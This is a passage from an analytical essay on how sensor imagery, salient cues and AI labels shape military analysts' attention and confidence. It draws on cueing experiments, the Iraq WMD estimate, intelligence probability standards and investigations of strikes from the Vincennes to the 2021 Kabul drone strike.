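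If the marks looked the same in both conditions, visual salience alone cannot explain this difference. Participants must have paid less attention to the marks, or relied on them less, because they had learned that some were wrong. This agrees with the earlier finding that people monitor a consistently accurate aid less closely.

The basic finding about marked targets has more support than the one about incident commanders. Yeh and her colleagues examined it again in two experiments in *Target cuing in visual search* (1999). Two more experiments, in *Head Up versus Head Down* (Yeh, Merlo and colleagues, 2003), compared helmet displays with handheld ones. In a 2023 study, 56 people searched for targets with head-mounted cues that were occasionally wrong, and the paper's title calls the cues *Fast, Accurate, But Sometimes Too-Compelling Support*.

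Salient marks can also direct people to information they have neglected. In *Eyes on the Mission* (Jei, Demir and Sasangohar, 2026), 25 military students protected a convoy in a simulated command centre with several large screens while an eye tracker recorded where they looked. If a student had not noticed a critical change, such as the loss of a drone, within three seconds, the system displayed a warning or a flashing box. The students performed significantly better with this help than without it.

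In interviews afterwards, 88 per cent of the students said they had not noticed the cues. If they remembered correctly, salience can guide attention without people's awareness, so an analyst's sincere statement that she considered everything equally would be poor evidence that she did. However, Jei and colleagues did not compare video with written or spoken information, so their experiment does not test whether the commanders at the simulated fire were typical.

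### Realistic images and "naive realism"

Yeh and Wickens also varied how realistic the terrain looked. *Effects of Cue Reliability, Realism, and Interactivity on Biases of Attention* (Yeh and Wickens, 2000) describes the difference as one of scene detail. In their 2001 article, they report that greater realism led participants to rely more on the marks, provided the marks were reliable.

One interpretation is that a lifelike scene made the whole display seem more believable, including the marks that software had added. Trusting the marks more for that reason would be a mistake, because a scene's detail is not evidence that they are right. But camouflaged targets may also be harder to find in a more detailed scene, which would be a good reason to rely on accurate marks. In her doctoral dissertation, *Attention and Trust Biases in the Design of Augmented Reality Displays*, Yeh (2000) found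 that realism did not directly influence trust in the display. This is some evidence against the first interpretation, although people may rely more on a display without saying they trust it more.

Harvey Smallman and Mark St. John, who study the design of military displays, used "naive realism" to mean a misplaced faith in realistic displays. People prefer such displays even when they perform no better, or worse, with them. Smallman and St. John argue that this happens because people overestimate how completely and accurately they perceive the world. People expect a lifelike picture to be as easy to understand as the world seems, and they overlook how much of any scene they miss.

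For example, an officer who wants to know which of two vehicles is closer to a bridge can measure the distances on a flat map with simple symbols. A three-dimensional view of the same area adds irrelevant trees, shadows and slopes, and its perspective makes the distances harder to compare. She might still choose the three-dimensional view if offered both.

Naive realism is a preference for realistic displays, whereas salience affects attention, and either can occur without the other. An officer who prefers lifelike video may still read all her messages, and a crude flashing dot can hold the attention of someone who dislikes it. The preference matters mainly because armed forces consult users when they choose equipment. If users tend to favour realistic displays however well or badly they perform with them, their approval is weak evidence that a display improves decisions.

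### Whether imagery prevents more errors than it causes

One objection to this research is that imagery also prevents errors. Live video can show a child walking towards a target in time for the crew to hold fire. A satellite image can reveal a playground beside a supposed barracks. Without imagery, a commander might depend on an old map or an informant with a grudge.

Some research supports this objection. The FAA, the American aviation regulator, flew drones during live-fire exercises for airport firefighters and gave the responders the video. Based on the footage and feedback, it reported that the video significantly improved incident commanders' situational awareness. Feedback is limited evidence, because commanders who miss a change usually don't know they missed it, so the eight commanders at the simulated plant fire might also have praised their video.

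*Impact of Increasing Situation Awareness Information Fidelity on Command Decision Making* reports a laboratory experiment that gave command staff more detailed information. The detail improved their awareness and performance when their workload was very low or very high. It may also have led to more micromanagement.

Extra imagery can help when it comes from a different viewpoint. In *Single versus dual video feed displays for dismounted soldiers*, 30 former infantry soldiers who were new to such video used either an aerial feed alone or aerial and ground feeds together. In work by the same research group, according to Americans for Ben-Gurion University's *BGU Researchers Help U.S. Army Improve Intelligence Gathering*, participants were better at both identification and orientation with a combined display. They generally preferred the ground video. These studies compared different amounts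 of video, so they do not show whether soldiers do better with video than without it.

The results for and against imagery are compatible if video helps people notice what it shows but makes them more likely to miss what it does not. The overall effect then depends on how much of the important information the video shows. Suppose ten important changes occur during an operation, and a commander without video learns of five on average. With video, she notices 90 per cent of the changes the camera shows but only 10 per cent of those reported only in messages. She would then notice an average of 6.6 changes if the camera showed seven of the ten, but 3.4 if it showed three.

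In the plant-fire exercise, researchers deliberately kept important changes off the video, so the results could show the video's drawbacks but hardly its benefits. In targeting, a camera can show people entering a street, but seldom what a building is for or who a man is. Video is therefore more likely to help a crew decide whether to delay an attack than whether it has the right target.

The experiments also leave open how trained imagery analysts would behave. The incident commanders were experienced in emergencies but not in interpreting drone video, the men on patrol were using an unfamiliar device, and the cueing experiments used simulated terrain. Analysts who have spent years with a sensor should know its blind spots better. Military experience alone did not remove the effect of marked targets in the 2001 experiment, where all the participants were military personnel. But searching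 for hidden objects for an hour or two is a different job from watching one house for weeks.

Analysts can also divide the work, with one watching the video and another reading the messages. This reduces the competition for each person's attention, but the commander may still not give the messages their proper weight. If the video is on a large screen in front of everyone and a message is on one analyst's monitor, the message can affect the decision only if somebody interrupts the people watching the video.

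## How a viewer becomes more certain than the evidence allows

People's confidence tends to depend more on the strength of evidence than on its weight. Strength is how far the evidence seems to favour one conclusion, and weight is how reliable and plentiful it is. In *The Weighing of Evidence and the Determinants of Confidence*, the psychologists Griffin and Tversky (1992) tested this with students who knew that a spun coin landed on one side 60 per cent of the time, but not which side. The students read the results of several series of spins and stated how sure they were that the coin favoured heads.

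| Result | Share of heads | Probability the result supports | Students' median confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 heads in 3 spins | 100% | 77% | 85% |
| 10 heads in 17 spins | 59% | 77% | 59.5% |
| 5 heads in 5 spins | 100% | 88% | 92.5% |
| 19 heads in 33 spins | 58% | 88% | 60% |

Five heads in five spins and 19 heads in 33 both have five more heads than tails. Each surplus head multiplies the odds by 0.6/0.4, or 1.5, so both results support odds of 7.6 to 1, or a probability of 88 per cent. The students were far surer after the short run, because it was all heads. They were a little too sure of short, one-sided runs and much too unsure of long, nearly even ones, so the larger error in this experiment was underconfidence. *The Effect of Information Strength and Weight on Behavior in Financial Markets* (Nelson, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2001) showed that strength and weight also affect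 how people trade in laboratory markets.

The coin experiment did not use images, so applying its result to imagery takes an extra step. An image is strong evidence in this sense when it closely resembles what the viewer is looking for. Suppose a drone films a man lifting a long object into a pickup truck. In blurred video there is a 70 per cent chance that the object is a metal tube, and in sharp video a 99 per cent chance. If three in ten such tubes in the area are rocket launchers and the rest are pipes, the sharper video raises the probability of a launcher only from 21 to 30 per cent, because it makes the object's shape clearer without showing what the tube is for. A viewer who can make out the man's fingers may still feel that she has seen him loading a rocket launcher.

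Officers may also be underconfident in the way the students were. Three weeks of records showing mostly ordinary deliveries to a building are dull and slightly mixed, like the 33 spins, and officers may give them too little weight when they also have ten seconds of striking video.

### Labels, expectations and repeated reports

A label that reaches an analyst before she has studied the image can anchor her judgement. Suppose it makes her 80 per cent sure that a truck is military, and she then sees a photograph from the ground that is eight times as likely if the truck is civilian. The odds that it is military should fall from 4:1 to 4:8, a probability of 33 per cent. If she lowers her estimate only to 60 per cent, the label is still influencing her more than it should. *AI and Strategic Decision-Making* (Hughes, Carter and colleagues, 2024) illustrates a similar risk but does not measure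 it. In its example, an AI-based report of an imminent attack keeps decision-makers alarmed after human analysts have found the danger to be lower. The experiment with pathologists by Rosbach and colleagues provides some measured evidence of anchoring on an AI's estimate.

Confirmation bias then affects how people interpret later evidence. In one of the best-documented cases in intelligence, the US National Intelligence Estimate of October 2002 wrongly judged that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and was rebuilding its nuclear programme. The *Case Study* of Iraq by the WMD Commission, the presidential commission that investigated the failure, traces how analysts reached these judgements. They began with a reasonable hypothesis, since Iraq had used chemical weapons and hidden its programmes before. Over time they came to presume that Iraq had the weapons, and began to require evidence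 that it did not.

For example, most agencies believed that Iraq was buying high-strength aluminium tubes to enrich uranium. The tubes had the same dimensions and material as those in rockets that Iraq had declared to inspectors in 1996. When Iraq explained that the tubes were for rockets, analysts called this a cover story. But Iraq would have given that explanation whether or not it was true, so it had a likelihood ratio close to 1 and should hardly have changed anyone's estimate. Analysts paid too little attention to the physical match with the rockets, which favoured the innocent explanation.

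Analysts read images in the same way. At one suspected site, they took graded topsoil as a sign that Iraq was hiding something. After the war, the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which analyses imagery for the US government, judged that the grading could have been routine. Analysts also reinterpreted faulty reports to fit the presumption. One source described a castor oil factory that could make the nerve agent sarin. The analysts knew that castor beans yield ricin, not sarin, but they concluded that the factory could make both instead of doubting the source.

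A viewer also becomes too certain when several reports repeat one source. If three independent reports are each three times as likely when a claim is true as when it is false, together they raise even odds to 27 to 1, or a probability of 96 per cent. If all three repeat one informant, the odds rise only to 3 to 1, or 75 per cent. The WMD Commission found that repeated reports on the same topic in the President's daily intelligence briefing gave an impression of confirmation, even when they came from the same source.

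The repetition can be harder to spot when it crosses subjects. Nearly all the information about Iraq's supposed mobile biological laboratories came from a fabricator code-named "Curveball". Some chemical weapons analysts had doubts about large stockpiles, but the biological reports persuaded them that Iraq was hiding chemical weapons too. One CIA analyst told the commission that "much of the CW confidence was built on the BW confidence", meaning chemical and biological warfare. A reader who saw two alarming assessments would have had little reason to suspect that Curveball's stories supported both.

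### Stacked judgements and the tanker trucks

The estimate stated that Iraq had restarted production of chemical weapons and probably held between 100 and 500 metric tons, much of it added in the past year. According to the WMD Commission, the claim about production relied mainly on satellite images and a chain of three inferences. The images showed "Samarra-type" tanker trucks, a distinctive model, at suspected weapons sites. Iraq had regularly used such trucks in chemical shipments in the late 1980s and during the Gulf War, so analysts inferred that chemical weapons were being moved. They then inferred from the scale of the activity that Iraq had already supplied chemical weapons to its forces, and from this that it must have resumed production within the past year.

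Suppose an analyst was 80 per cent sure of each of the three inferences, and errors in them were independent. The probability that all three were right would be 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 51 per cent. An analyst who treated the first two as settled would report the conclusion at 80 per cent, about 29 points too high. The true figure could be as high as 80 per cent if the errors tended to occur together, and would be 40 per cent if no two of them could occur together.

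The 51 per cent is the probability that the argument works. The probability that its conclusion is true can be higher, because Iraq might have been making chemical weapons even if the trucks carried something else. If there were a 20 per cent chance of that whenever the argument failed, the probability of renewed production would be 0.51 + 0.49 × 0.20, or about 61 per cent. Other evidence can therefore support a conclusion when one argument for it fails, but in this case there was little. The agencies had several human reports of renewed production but rated none of them "highly reliable" and only six "moderately reliable".

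The Senate Intelligence Committee had identified the same fault in 2004. It found that analysts built on earlier judgements "without carrying forward the uncertainties", a practice it called "layering", according to the Los Angeles Times' *CIA Iraq ‘Failures’ Condemned*.

The first inference about the trucks was wrong. After the invasion, the Iraq Survey Group, which led the search for the weapons, inspected in depth the two sites that had shown the strongest signs of chemical shipments and found no chemical munitions at either. It concluded that Iraq had destroyed its undeclared stockpile in 1991 and found no credible sign of later production. The NGA re-examined the images of one site, the Al Musayyib Barracks, using the inspections and interviews with former commanders, and attributed the activity there to ordinary maintenance and logistics. The WMD Commission suggested that analysts should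 have considered whether the tankers were for water supply or firefighting.

### More images mistaken for more activity

Analysts also believed that shipments had increased since March 2002, the month the United States expanded its satellite coverage of Baghdad and suspected weapons sites. The volume of imagery collected on Iraq's weapons programmes more than doubled over 2001 and 2002. Some analysts did not know that coverage had expanded, so they could mistake more photographs of trucks for more trucks.

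For example, if a tanker is at a depot on one day in ten, ten images taken on different days will show it once on average, and 40 will show it four times. Sightings quadruple even though Iraq has changed nothing. The share of images that show a tanker is still 10 per cent, and an analyst needs that share, not the count, to detect a change.

Even the share is useful only if there are earlier images of the site to compare it with. Analysts could compare 2002 with earlier years for sites that satellites had already covered regularly. Al Musayyib had no baseline because nobody had previously connected it with chemical or biological weapons, yet analysts confidently reported that activity there had grown. The WMD Commission concluded that the extra images may have accounted for at least part of the apparent increase, and it blamed poor communication between the people who collected the images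 and those who interpreted them.

A drone crew can make the same mistake on a smaller scale. If a drone spends two hours over a house on Monday and ten on Tuesday, the crew will probably record more visitors on Tuesday even if the household's habits haven't changed.

These analysts had months to work, and no software recommended a conclusion to them, so speed and automation cannot explain their errors. The commission found no evidence that political pressure had influenced the assessments, although it relied partly on the analysts' denials. It also investigated an estimate already known to have failed, so its findings cannot show how often similar reasoning produces a correct answer.

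### When "possible" becomes a fact

Doubt can also disappear when someone summarizes an assessment. An analyst may write "possible weapons store", and a colleague may then mark the building on a map with the same symbol that marks confirmed stores. The colleague has not made a new judgement about the building, but anyone who sees only the map will think somebody has confirmed the weapons store.

The Iraq estimate shows how this can happen in writing. The classified text read "We assess that Baghdad has begun renewed production" of four chemical agents. The unclassified version, which the government published in October 2002, omitted "We assess that". The Carnegie Endowment (2004), an American think tank, reported that the editors removed "we judge" or "we assess" from five key findings. The editors also removed the agencies' admission that they had "little specific information" on the chemical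 stockpile, according to an account reproduced by Global Policy Forum.

Intelligence officials told Senate staff that they had removed "we" for stylistic reasons, because the paper would represent the whole government. Even if that was the reason, the text was still misleading. The Los Angeles Times' *Key Revisions Were Made to CIA Document* shows that the editors kept one sign of doubt, which the Carnegie Endowment's quotation leaves out. The published version described Iraq's production as "probably including" the four named agents. Readers could therefore tell that the agencies were unsure which agents Iraq was making, but not that they were unsure whether it was making any.

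Even the classified wording was not very precise, because "we assess" marks a statement as a judgement without indicating whether its probability is 55 or 95 per cent. No one has measured how much more certain the published version made its readers.

### Likelihood and analytic confidence

US intelligence agencies must now express likelihood and analytic confidence separately under Intelligence Community Directive 203, *Analytic Standards* (2015), which the Office of the Director of National Intelligence has since amended. Likelihood is the probability that something is true or will happen. Analytic confidence is how good the basis for that judgement is, including the quality and quantity of the sources and how well the analysts understand the subject. An assessment that expresses likelihood in words must use one of two sets of terms.

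| Terms | Probability |
|---|---|
| Almost no chance, or remote | 1–5% |
| Very unlikely, or highly improbable | 5–20% |
| Unlikely, or improbable | 20–45% |
| Roughly even chance, or roughly even odds | 45–55% |
| Likely, or probable | 55–80% |
| Very likely, or highly probable | 80–95% |
| Almost certain, or nearly certain | 95–99% |

The scale makes it easier to notice when uncertain judgements build on one another. If a conclusion depends on three independent steps that are each "likely", its probability is between 17 and 51 per cent, so it is at best a "roughly even chance" and may be "very unlikely". The directive also gives a numerical range for "nearly certain", while the American strike policies give none for "near certainty". However, the directive governs intelligence assessments, not a commander's decision to attack.

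Two judgements can have the same likelihood but very different levels of confidence. Suppose analysts think each of two buildings is 70 per cent likely to be a weapons store. They have months of reports from several independent sources on the first, but only a single ambiguous image and a guess about what is usual in the area for the second. If both estimates are well calibrated, an attack on either building has the same chance of hitting a weapons store. But one new report could easily move the second estimate to 30 or 90 per cent, while it would hardly change the first. A further check is therefore likely to be worth a commander's time when confidence is low. Confidence corresponds roughly to what Griffin and Tversky call the weight of evidence, which people tend to neglect.

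The directive forbids analysts to put a confidence level and a degree of likelihood in the same sentence. An analyst should not write "we have high confidence that an attack is likely", because a reader could take "high confidence" to mean that the attack is very probable. She might instead write: "The building is likely to be a weapons store. Our confidence is low because the only image is two years old." Even senior officials asked questions that showed confusion when assessments combined the two in one sentence, according to the National Intelligence University, which trains American intelligence staff. The two measures also tend to rise and fall together, which *The application of Dempster-Shafer theory* gives as one reason people confuse them.

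Better vocabulary only partly solves the problem. The 2002 estimate gave its nuclear judgement "moderate confidence", and the judgement was wrong. The terms help only if analysts assess their evidence honestly and their wording reaches the decision-maker unchanged. The directive addresses part of the problem with maps by applying the same standards to assessments presented entirely in visual form, which it allows.

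### Conveying the uncertainty of AI output

AI adds uncertainties that these scales did not originally address, such as a classifier's error rates and the origin of its training data. Hughes and colleagues studied how to convey these uncertainties to senior British officials, in work for the Alan Turing Institute's Centre for Emerging Technology and Security. They interviewed or held focus groups with 30 people, mostly from intelligence and government, and ran an exercise in which 16 senior officials discussed a fictional threat to an election, based on invented results from a machine-learning classifier.

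The officials were more sceptical of the AI-based intelligence than of other sources. They were uncomfortable with outputs nobody could explain and wanted other evidence to corroborate them. They generally trusted AI more to detect that something had happened than to establish why. Most thought the results justified further investigation but not, on their own, a high-stakes decision. One participant admitted knowing too little about AI to feel able to decide. Participants with technical knowledge led the discussion, leaving others out of parts of it.

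This finding is evidence against the idea that people automatically become surer when a machine is involved, but it applies to particular conditions. The officials knew that the intelligence came from AI, whereas a commander looking at a building marked on a map may not know that software identified it. The officials also knew that researchers were watching them, and they could question an expert in the room. The researchers did not give another group the same intelligence from a human source, so the exercise does not measure how much the AI label lowered anyone's confidence. The study also concerned national strategy and excluded tactical decisions.

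Hughes and colleagues propose simplifying the technical information in stages. An analyst would see the model's detailed error rates and the origin of its data. She would reduce these to two measures, the model's accuracy and its past consistency, and combine them into a single rating of "statistical confidence". That rating would help determine the wording of the final assessment. Readers with technical expertise could ask for the details. The researchers add that the final report may usually need to state only that AI was used, since the analyst has already allowed for its limits.

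Simplifying is reasonable because a busy minister cannot interpret a table of error rates. One interviewee thought that a report had "gone wrong" if reading it required any skill. But a single rating can conceal differences that matter in targeting. A model that is right 90 per cent of the time in some places and 60 per cent in others might receive the same rating as one that is right 75 per cent of the time everywhere. An officer using the first model would want to know which kind of place she was looking at. Neither accuracy nor consistency reflects the base rate, so the analyst would have to include it separately.

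There is little research on what analysts do with such ratings. The Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, an American government research centre, found that it is still unclear how analysts use the uncertainty information that current AI models generate, or how much it affects their trust in the models and reliance on them.

### Why following advice is not a measure of certainty

Most experiments on automation bias measure whether people follow a machine's advice, not how sure they feel. A person may adopt an answer while doubting it, as Holbrook's participants did when they switched to the robot's view without becoming any more confident. A person may also become more confident without changing their answer. Suppose an analyst is 70 per cent sure that she sees a rifle, and becomes 95 per cent sure when the software labels the object "rifle". An experiment that counts changed answers will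 record no effect, but she may now be willing to approve an attack. Some of her extra certainty may be justified, but very little of it is if she and the software are both responding to the same misleading shadow.

A few experiments have measured participants' confidence. Most of the Australian cadets felt they had decided correctly with or without a label, so there is no sign that labels inflated their certainty. The pilots' false memories of a fire were discovered only afterwards, so they do not show how sure the pilots were when they acted.

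More direct evidence comes from a randomized experiment on AI-assisted decisions outside the military. *As Confidence Aligns* (2025) found that people's confidence in themselves moved towards the confidence the AI displayed. For most users, this could make their confidence a worse guide to their accuracy. If a person is right 70 per cent of the time and 70 per cent confident, but her confidence rises to 85 per cent after working with an AI that reports 95, she has become overconfident even though her accuracy has not fallen. An AI that reported 55 per cent could make her underconfident in the same way.

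Some of this alignment could be sensible while the AI is giving advice, because a good adviser's agreement is a reason to be more certain. But the effect sometimes persisted after the AI stopped advising. The AI's earlier confidence was then no reason for people to trust their unaided answers more, unless they had learned to do the task better.

*Are You Really Sure?* (2024) examined the connection between people's self-confidence and their reliance on AI in three studies. The first found a link between how well people's self-confidence matched their accuracy and how appropriately they relied on the AI. This makes sense because people who overrate their judgement will tend to reject good advice, and people who underrate it will tend to accept bad advice. The second study tested three ways of correcting self-confidence. The third added such a correction to decisions made with AI and found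 both benefits and limitations.

Neither work tested imagery analysts or decisions about attacks. To find out whether sensor imagery and AI labels make analysts too sure, researchers could show them clips whose true content is known, with and without labels, and ask each time how likely their identification is to be right. They could then check what share of the identifications rated 90 per cent certain were right, and whether that share fell when the image was sharper or the software's label matched theirs.

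## Strikes and shootdowns in which sensor evidence was misread

Investigations of real attacks show how people interpreted sensor evidence, and they allow a rough test of which bias was at work. Automation bias fits only if the machine was wrong and its users accepted its output. Confirmation bias fits only if people held the belief before they saw the signs that seemed to support it. An explanation based on salience should have evidence that a display drew attention away from better information.

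### The airliner that was climbing

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people on board. Writers on automation bias often cite the case because the ship carried Aegis, a computerized system that tracks aircraft by radar and controls weapons. Aegis had tracked the airliner correctly, though Time reported that Navy leaders had feared it had misidentified the plane as a fighter.

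*Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (Fogarty, 1988), the report of the official inquiry, compared data tapes from the *Vincennes* with the crew's testimony. The airliner took off from Bandar Abbas, a joint military and civilian airfield, while the ship was fighting Iranian gunboats. It climbed steadily in a civilian air corridor and transmitted only a civilian identification code. However, the ship's identification supervisor saw a military code that the crew associated with Iranian F-14 fighters, and he announced that the aircraft was an F-14.

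The military code probably came from a military aircraft on the ground. The supervisor had selected the airliner as it left Bandar Abbas, but his equipment would keep querying the area around the airfield until he moved the search area by hand. He left it there for almost 90 seconds while the airliner flew on. The main Aegis system never attached the military code to the airliner.

When the aircraft was about 15 nautical miles away, another crew member began reporting that it was descending. The tapes show that it was still climbing, but several men later remembered much lower altitudes.

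| Point in the flight | Recorded altitude | Altitude a crew member remembered |
|---|---|---|
| 15 nautical miles away | 11,000 feet | 7,700 feet |
| Missile launch, 10 nautical miles away | 12,950 feet | 7,800 feet |
| Missile impact, 8 nautical miles away | 13,500 feet | 7,000 feet |

One man remembered an altitude of 7,800 feet, which matched the altitude recorded 33 seconds after the missile hit, when the airliner was falling into the sea. He had apparently seen a real reading but remembered it as earlier than it was. That explains his testimony, but not his colleagues' reports before the launch that the aircraft was descending.

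Navy medical specialists told the inquiry that stress and "scenario fulfillment" may have played a major role. They meant that crew members, convinced that they faced an F-14, unconsciously distorted the data to fit an attack. The officer who advised the captain on air threats could have read the correct altitude on the console in front of him, but he passed on what his colleagues told him. He later testified that he had "no reason to doubt them". Fogarty concluded that the captain, Will Rogers, might not have fired if he had relied only on the system's data.

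Confirmation bias therefore fits the altitude error best. The crew didn't show algorithm aversion either, since nobody considered the correct altitude and rejected it. The supervisor did trust a machine reading too readily when he saw the military code, but his own mistake had linked it to the wrong aircraft. The display may also have contributed. An operator had labeled the aircraft "F-14" on the large screens that the senior officers watched, and those screens could not show altitude in real time. This made the false identification more prominent than the altitude reading that could have cast doubt on it.

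Senior officers disagreed about how much the errors mattered. Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, stressed that no sensor had clearly shown that the aircraft was not an F-14. It was flying towards the ship and had not answered repeated warnings, and Rogers had less than five minutes to decide. Crowe thought the false report of a descent was unlikely to have been decisive, because a climbing aircraft could also have attacked. General George Crist, head of US Central Command, thought the report might have been pivotal.

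Crowe was right that altitude alone could not rule out a fighter, but that is only weak evidence that the aircraft was one. Ten civilian flights were due to leave Bandar Abbas that day, while Fogarty lists only eight F-14 patrols from there over the previous eight days. The gun battle and warnings of a holiday attack made a fighter more likely than on an ordinary day, though nobody can say by how much. One officer on the *Vincennes* called out that the aircraft might be commercial, and Rogers raised his hand to acknowledge him. Crew members on the *Sides*, a nearby American ship, had identified it as an Iranian airliner.

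Rogers held fire when the aircraft passed the 20-mile point at which he had planned to engage it, because his ship had detected no fighter radar. Fogarty found no negligence by any of the crew.

### Patriot crews and the wrong label

The Patriot shootdowns of 2003 are a better example of automation bias. Patriot is an air-defence system whose computers classify the objects its radar detects and can launch missiles at them. During the invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries shot down a British fighter and an American one, killing three aircrew. In a third incident, a Patriot tracked another American fighter, which bombed a radar in response, according to Fox News.

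The Patriot system had classified the British Tornado aircraft as a missile that homes in on radars and the American F/A-18 as a ballistic missile. The crews did not overrule either label. A psychologist who had worked on Patriot since the 1970s explained for the think tank CNAS (2017) that the system can work in a semi-automatic or an automatic mode. In automatic mode it can fire unless a person intervenes, so a crew can make a fatal error by doing nothing.

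The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US defence secretary, found that Patriot's operating procedure was largely automatic and that the Army had trained operators to trust the software, according to MIT Technology Review. SpaceNews reported that the identification systems worked poorly and that the batteries could not combine their radar data with data from other sensors. The Army acknowledged in a briefing, quoted in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), that operators had trained mainly against ballistic missiles for 12 years and that some of the skills they needed to track aircraft had weakened.

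The board called the identification problem "not exactly a surprise" and could not understand why nobody had properly fixed it, according to Arms Control Wonk's *Patriot Performance in Iraq*. The Army therefore had reason to rely on the labels less than it did. The individual operators may not have been biased under Jovchevski and colleagues' definition, though, because a crew without data from other sensors had little to check the labels against, and only seconds or minutes to do so. The excessive reliance resulted partly from how the Army had equipped and trained its crews.

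The US Army Research Laboratory put friendly fire at 18 per cent of Patriot engagements. That matches two friendly aircraft out of 11 targets, if Patriot also hit nine Iraqi missiles. Even a very accurate classifier can produce such a rate when friendly aircraft far outnumber missiles. Suppose the batteries tracked 10,000 friendly flights and nine missiles, and the software mistook one aircraft in 5,000 for a missile. It would misclassify two aircraft, and if it also identified all nine missiles correctly, 18 per cent of the targets it labelled as missiles would be friendly. An operator who had seen the software classify thousands of aircraft correctly would have had little reason to suspect that almost one in five of its missile warnings was false.

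Ignoring the labels would have been risky too, because a crew that waited for confirmation of every missile might have let one through. But the United States and its allies had deployed 62 batteries against an Iraqi missile force that turned out to be weaker than expected, so the crews had far more opportunities to trust a wrong label than to stop a missile.

### A convoy in Uruzgan

On 21 February 2010 American helicopters attacked three vehicles in Uruzgan province, Afghanistan, killing as many as 23 civilians. A drone crew in Nevada had followed the convoy for hours, suspecting that it carried fighters who planned to attack American and Afghan troops nearby. Analysts in Florida watching the same video reported children, but the crew doubted them, and by the time of the attack the children were described in the messages as "adolescents".

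Major General Timothy McHale, who investigated the attack for the US military, blamed the drone crew for inaccurate reporting and command posts for failing to give the ground commander the evidence that the vehicles were not hostile. The crew's behaviour is consistent with confirmation bias, because they questioned signs of civilians more than signs of fighters. The salience of the video is a poor explanation for the ground commander's decision, because he depended on other people's descriptions of it. The analysts had noticed the children, but their doubts did not reach him intact.

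### The Gaza beach and other misread video

Before the attack on the Gaza beach on 16 July 2014, Israeli forces had intelligence that Hamas fighters would gather at a compound in the harbour. They had bombed a container there the previous day, believing it held ammunition. At about 4 pm, drone operators saw several figures run into the compound towards the container and identified them as fighters. The first missile killed one child. A second killed three more children as they fled along the public beach.

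Krebs reconstructs the decision from the Israeli government's response to a court petition, because Israel has not released the investigation. To justify the identification, the government cited the intelligence, the earlier bombing, a recent Hamas attack on an Israeli base, and the belief that only Hamas fighters could enter the fenced compound. These were reasons to expect fighters, but the operators could not see any of them in the figures. The only visible sign the government cited was that the figures moved "swiftly", which children on a beach also do. A naval intelligence officer testified that children and men run differently and that he "had a feeling" the missiles had hit adults.

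Krebs attributes the identification largely to confirmation bias and related errors, but the video's lack of clarity could also account for part of it. An Israeli expert who reviewed the video said that it was very difficult to tell that the figures were not adults, and some of those involved still could not see children after learning the truth. These witnesses had an interest in saying so. If they were right, the operators could not have distinguished a man from a 10-year-old on the video. Its likelihood ratio on that question would then have been about 1, so the operators should have remained as unsure as they were before watching it, and confirmation bias would explain why they became sure anyway.

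The operators did have doubts about where the compound ended. After the first missile, they asked about this by radio because they feared that firing at people on the open beach would endanger civilians. Krebs found no sign that anyone answered before the second missile. She suggests that the vivid threat on the screen made waiting harder. That is possible, but poor communication alone would explain the missing answer.

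Salience is a more likely explanation for the error in an earlier Israeli attack. On 4 January 2009 Israeli soldiers in Gaza ordered about 100 members of the Al-Samouni family to gather in one house. The next morning five men stepped outside to collect firewood. Commanders watching grainy drone images mistook the wood for rocket-propelled grenades, and the shelling that followed killed 21 people. Ground troops knew that families had gathered there, and Krebs infers that the drone image led commanders to disregard this knowledge. The investigation did not establish whether the information had ever reached the commanders, or whether they had it in mind when they decided.

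In 2015 an American aircrew attacked a hospital in Kunduz, killing 42 people, although their sensor had correctly located the intended target. The sensor had first shown an empty field, because the aircraft was flying farther out than planned and its targeting had become less accurate. The crew searched nearby for a large building and found the hospital about 300 metres away. When the navigator questioned the distance, the sensor operator returned to the original coordinates, and this time the sensor showed the intended building. The crew then asked the ground force for a description and learned that the target had an arch-shaped gate. They found a covered gate at the hospital and agreed that it matched. As on the *Vincennes*, the crew trusted their own interpretation over a correct machine output, though the earlier error had given them a reason to distrust the coordinates.

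### Kabul, 29 August 2021

Three days before the Kabul strike, an attack at the city's airport killed 13 Americans. US forces were expecting another and had a report of a white Toyota Corolla and a motorcycle. On the morning of 29 August, a drone detected a white Corolla driving to a compound that US forces associated with ISIS-K, the Afghan branch of the Islamic State. That was a sensible reason to follow the car. The driver was Zemari Ahmadi, a 43-year-old electrical engineer who worked for an American aid organization.

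According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, a strike cell in Qatar (a team that finds and attacks targets as they appear) made a series of assumptions about him over the next eight hours. The redacted Central Command investigation that Krebs examined records how analysts interpreted what they saw.

| What the video showed | How the analysts interpreted it | Why it was weak evidence |
|---|---|---|
| An irregular route with several stops | Evasive driving to avoid security cameras before an attack | A man at work in a city also makes stops |
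| Men carrying bags or boxes, and a driver loading items carefully | Explosives, judging by their size, apparent weight and handling | Containers of water, which Ahmadi loaded, are also heavy |
| A motorcycle nearby | The second vehicle in the intelligence report | Motorcycles are common in Kabul |
| A gate closing behind the car, and a person approaching it in the courtyard | A staging site and another member of the plot | Families also close their gates and greet people who arrive |

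Small exaggerations compound quickly when analysts interpret many signs this way. Suppose the odds that Ahmadi was a bomber were 1 to 20 before the analysts considered these four signs. If they treated each sign as three times as likely with a bomber as with an innocent driver, and as independent of the others, the probability would rise from about 5 to 80 per cent. If each sign was only 1.2 times as likely with a bomber, the probability would rise to only about 9 per cent. More hours of video gave the analysts more chances to add such signs, so the long surveillance could have made them more certain without making them better informed.

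Ahmadi finally parked in a residential courtyard where trees and an overhang blocked part of the camera's view, and the video was too poor to identify the civilians in or near the courtyard. One analyst eventually saw more movement from the house but said there was no time to react.

#### What the inspector general concluded

The military first called the attack a "righteous strike". A *New York Times* investigation challenged that account, and Central Command completed its own inquiry within two weeks. Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin then ordered a second review by someone outside the chain of command that had planned the strike. Lieutenant General Sami Said, the Air Force inspector general, carried it out in 45 days and interviewed 29 people, 22 of whom had taken part in the operation.

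Said attributed the US drone strike in Kabul to "execution errors combined with confirmation bias and communication breakdowns", according to Axios' *Pentagon review finds no violation of law in drone strike* (2021). He also named the heightened threat as a cause, Stars and Stripes (2021) reported. One error was failing to notice a child just before the strike, according to JURIST's *Military investigation finds US Kabul drone strike caused by errors* (2021). The video showed evidence of a child two minutes before the strike. Said found no criminal negligence or violation of the law.

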